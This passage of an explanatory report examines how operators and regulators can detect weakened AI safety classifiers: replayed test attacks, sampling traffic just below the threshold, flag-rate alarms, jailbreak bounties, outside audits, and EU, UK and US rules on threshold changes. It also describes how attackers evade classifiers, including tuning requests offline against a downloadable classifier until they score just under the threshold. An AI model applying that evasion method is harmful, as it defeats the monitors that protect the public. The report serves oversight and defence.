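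A classifier can score every request without blocking any, for example when it is in logging mode. The operator should also send a forbidden test request through each product and confirm that the classifier blocked it. A refusal isn't enough evidence, because it may have come from the model instead of the classifier. Antivirus users run a similar test with a harmless file that every scanner should detect.

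Test requests that score just above the approved threshold can also reveal a weakening. If the threshold is 0.70 and a request that has always scored 0.71 gets through, somebody has moved the threshold or the scores have shifted.

### Reading what falls just below the threshold

Replays use attacks the operator already knows about. To find others, reviewers have to read live traffic, and the best place to look is just below the threshold.

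Suppose a large service blocks requests that score 0.70 or more, and 20,000 requests a day score between 0.50 and 0.70. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find 5 that are harmful. That is 0.5%, which suggests about 100 misses a day in this band. With only 5 harmful requests in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 230. If reviewers read 10,000 requests and found 50, the range would narrow to about 75 to 130, but at a minute per request the review would take almost 170 hours.

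Sampling all traffic would be much less efficient. If the service handles 10 million requests a day, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of those 100 misses.

Reviewers' mistakes can easily outnumber the real misses when harmful requests are this rare, so a second person should confirm each finding.

The estimate is a minimum because it also leaves out the most skilful attackers, whose requests score far below 0.50. Reviewers can find some of these attackers by reading the traffic of accounts they already suspect for other reasons. They can't make the estimate or read past traffic for customers whose conversations the operator has agreed not to store, so replay is the main check on the protection around those accounts.

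Managers may drop such tests when the results are bad, as U.S. Bank's did. An operator should therefore decide in advance what share of harmful requests in the band will trigger a review of the threshold, and who will hear about it.

### Alarms on the flag rate

The flag rate is the easiest number to monitor. If a service receives a million requests a day and normally flags 0.05% of them, it will average about 500 flags a day, and on most days chance alone would move that count by fewer than 45. A day with 350 flags therefore needs an explanation. Traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, so it makes sense to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

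A product with 10,000 requests a day would average only 5 flags a day, and by chance it would have none on two or three days a year. Weekly totals work better at that volume.

An alarm for sudden drops will miss a slow decline. If the flag rate falls by 1% every week, it will be 41% lower after a year, and no single week will have looked unusual. The operator should also compare the current rate with the rate at launch, and count blocks separately from flags to catch a switch to logging mode.

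A fall in the flag rate may also mean that the classifier has improved, as Anthropic intended when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. A broken filter can produce the same fall on a chart, and the other checks help to tell the two apart.

| Why the flag rate fell | Catch rate on replayed attacks | Harmful share just below the threshold | Share of traffic scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | Same or higher | Lower | Same |
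| Fewer attacks | Same | Lower | Same |
| Looser threshold | Lower | Higher | Same |
| Attackers have a new disguise | Same | Higher, or lower if the disguise is very good | Same |
| One product lost its filter | Lower through that product | Nothing to sample there | Lower |

The table also shows where these checks can fail. If attackers disguise their requests very well, the requests score too low to appear in the band below the threshold, and the results look the same as if the attackers had given up. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to have people try to break the system with new attacks.

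### What outsiders can test

Some of those people should be outside the company, which can otherwise ignore results it dislikes. Anthropic launched a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

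A bug bounty can show that an attack exists, but not what share of attacks get through. A month without reports may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that researchers found a better-paid bounty elsewhere. A company can make its bounty more useful for detecting change by recording how long each successful attack took to develop. If the typical time falls from 40 hours to 10, either the safeguards have weakened or the attackers have improved, and both call for a response. The company can also pay for proof that an old, supposedly fixed jailbreak works again.

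Paying for reports by severity would discourage some of the most useful ones. Suppose a researcher notices that Fable 5 now answers a low-risk question it blocked last month. The answer may be harmless, and so count as only informational on Anthropic's proposed scale, but the change could be an early sign that a threshold has moved.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives selected outsiders better access to general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it provide an adequate number of independent evaluators with free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already judged acceptable. Evaluators can therefore run the same attacks with and without the classifiers and measure what the classifiers add. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't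 delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

Governments also test safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share any new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, so that others can test them independently.

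Those commitments cover new models and repairs, but they don't clearly cover changes meant to reduce false positives, such as the narrower biology classifier of August 2026. Changes of that kind are the most likely to let more attacks through. Anthropic may have shared the classifier anyway, but a small addition to the commitments would make clear that they cover such changes.

The public also gets little detail about the results. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a catch rate, outsiders cannot compare that verdict with later ones.

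Outsiders need a way to check any error rates that companies publish. Zornetta (2026) writes that critics have long seen social media platforms' transparency reports as closer to public relations than to accountability. She considers independent audits one of the EU Digital Services Act's most significant answers to this problem.

### The law in December 2026

Five sets of rules in the EU, the UK and the United States are relevant to changes to safety classifiers. None of them mentions a classifier's threshold, so the last column is an interpretation of how their general wording would apply.

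| Rules | Whom they bind | Would moving a threshold trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | Yes, if it materially undermines the company's case that the model is safe enough |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries, except most small firms | No, though the next yearly report should reflect the result |
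| UK Online Safety Act | Search services, and services where users share content | Yes, if the change is significant |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Only if it amounts to a material change to the company's published safety framework |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same group as in California | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 |

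**The EU code of practice.** The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, begin on 2 August 2026.

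Each company that signs writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable and listing conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

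The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines "model" to include versions with different safety mitigations, and gives filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a mitigation. A version with a much looser filter should therefore count as a changed model, although a company could argue that its classifier isn't part of the model.

A company could still make several small changes without updating its report, because each might be too minor to undermine the justification. The most capable models also need an updated report every six months, but the company can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) haven't changed. A company that has altered only its classifier might claim that exception. It could voluntarily close this gap by including a maximum miss rate among the conditions in its report.

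The code also depends on companies noticing when a safeguard weakens by accident, because the time for updating the report starts only once they become aware of it. It requires monitoring after release and asks companies to allow a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates a mitigation. But an operator that never counts its unscored traffic could still stay unaware for a long time.

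The EU wrote the Digital Services Act mainly for services that carry or store other people's content, so it applies clearly to Facebook's filters but less clearly to a classifier on a company's own chatbot. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The European Commission says the reports have been due at least once a year since February 2024.

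A platform can move a threshold in March without telling anyone, and the effect may not become public until the following year, if at all. If 10 posts in a million break the rules, a filter that removes nothing is 99.999% accurate, so an "accuracy" figure would hardly change if a working filter stopped removing anything.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy criticises the law for not requiring companies to report precision and recall (the share of harmful items caught). He thinks these figures are unlikely to appear in the basic reports but may emerge as regulators look more closely at the largest platforms and search engines.

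The reports have at least become easier to compare. They now use a common machine-readable template, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Companies may still fill it in differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the quality of the data from the eight largest social media platforms after the change.

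The UK's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to carry out a further risk assessment before making any significant change to their design or operation. The Act doesn't say how large a change has to be to count as significant. Turning off a filter for terrorist content on a large social network surely would count. Moving the filter's threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 probably wouldn't, and a service might make ten such moves without any of them requiring an assessment.

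The Act most clearly covers AI chatbots that search the web or let users share what the chatbot produces. A private conversation between one person and a model fits the Act's categories less well.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, has come closer than the other authorities to regulating a threshold directly. Its decision in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, and a resized or slightly altered copy gets a similar code. The threshold sets how similar two codes must be to count as a match. The software misses altered copies if the threshold is too strict and flags innocent pictures if it is too loose.

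Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* would have services set this matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". The parallel measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* covers several groups, including services that have more than 700,000 monthly UK users and are at high risk of this abuse. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* says more human review is likely to be appropriate when a service favours recall, because false positives become more likely. It also says services should assign reviewers based on documented evidence of performance.

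Ofcom doesn't set a number for false positives or misses, and its codes recommend measures for meeting the Act's duties. A service that changed its matching threshold would need to be able to defend the new balance between them, but the wording quoted here doesn't require it to announce the change. A similar rule for AI classifiers would at least require a company to measure misses as well as false positives.

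California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that phrase.

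If a framework says only that the company uses classifiers, the company can change a threshold without modifying the framework, because that statement remains accurate. Separately, the company must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified" model, but the company itself decides when a model meets that description, in the way its framework describes.

The duty to follow the framework could matter more. If a developer promised in its framework to keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as an earlier version, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could break the law by letting them become weaker than that, even if nobody edited the framework. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules give precise promises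 legal force, but they also give companies a reason to make vague ones.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it doesn't bind anyone. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in January 2028. New York's similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require independent audits.

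The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must report material deviations from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor with that access could compare the live thresholds with the record of approved changes. But the audit covers compliance with the Act, which leaves much of the detail to the company's framework. If the framework doesn't mention thresholds, an auditor may have no grounds to report that one has changed. Latham & Watkins suggests that internal controls could include procedures for managing changes to the framework. If those procedures also covered classifier settings, the auditor could check threshold changes against them.

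The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is 0.6% of the lowest revenue at which the audit rule applies to a developer. Damage to a company's reputation from a bad audit would probably be a stronger deterrent. Both American laws cover only catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't apply to a weaker harassment filter. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

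### Publishing thresholds or error rates

The July list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow doesn't include Anthropic's thresholds. Readers can compare the list with later announcements to see when the policy changes, but a threshold change would not alter the list.

Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders notice such a change and ask for an explanation. The objection is that it would also help attackers, but that depends mostly on whether they can see the scores. If they can't, knowing that the threshold is 0.70 is of little use, because they still have to send a request to find out whether it gets through.

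But if the operator uses a classifier that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, an attacker could rewrite a request on their own computer until it scored 0.69, then send it only once. Retry limits and account bans wouldn't help, because the operator would never see the failed attempts.

The public would also learn less from a published threshold than it might expect, because the same number can be strict on one version of a classifier and loose on the next. A company could keep its threshold at 0.70 for years while retraining, exemptions and unfiltered products weakened the protection.

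Error rates are more informative and usually safer to publish. A company could report the share of attacks the classifier catches in a secret test set, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and the share of traffic scored, each beside the previous version's figure. Attackers might learn that the cybersecurity classifier is weaker than the biology one, but they wouldn't learn how to get past it. A single average for a whole subject also hides its weak spots from attackers, but this makes the figure less useful to everyone else.

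Self-reported error rates can mislead because the company chooses the test. It can fill the secret collection with easy attacks, or leave out a product that lost its filter. A confidential audit addresses this because the auditor can examine the attacks, thresholds, exemptions and record of changes without making them public.

The law already allows this division. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary. California lets companies redact documents to protect public safety, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, whom the company pays. A bare verdict of "substantially compliant" would also be as hard to compare from year to year as "extraordinarily strong".

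Published rates and confidential audits work better together than either does alone. For example, an auditor could confirm that a cybersecurity classifier caught 95% of 3,100 secret test attacks in June and 92% in December, and that it scored 99.8% of traffic on both dates. The auditor could also confirm that a named executive had approved a looser threshold in October. Readers could then ask whether the benefits of the looser threshold justified the three-point drop, while attackers would still have to find a way past the classifier by trial and error.
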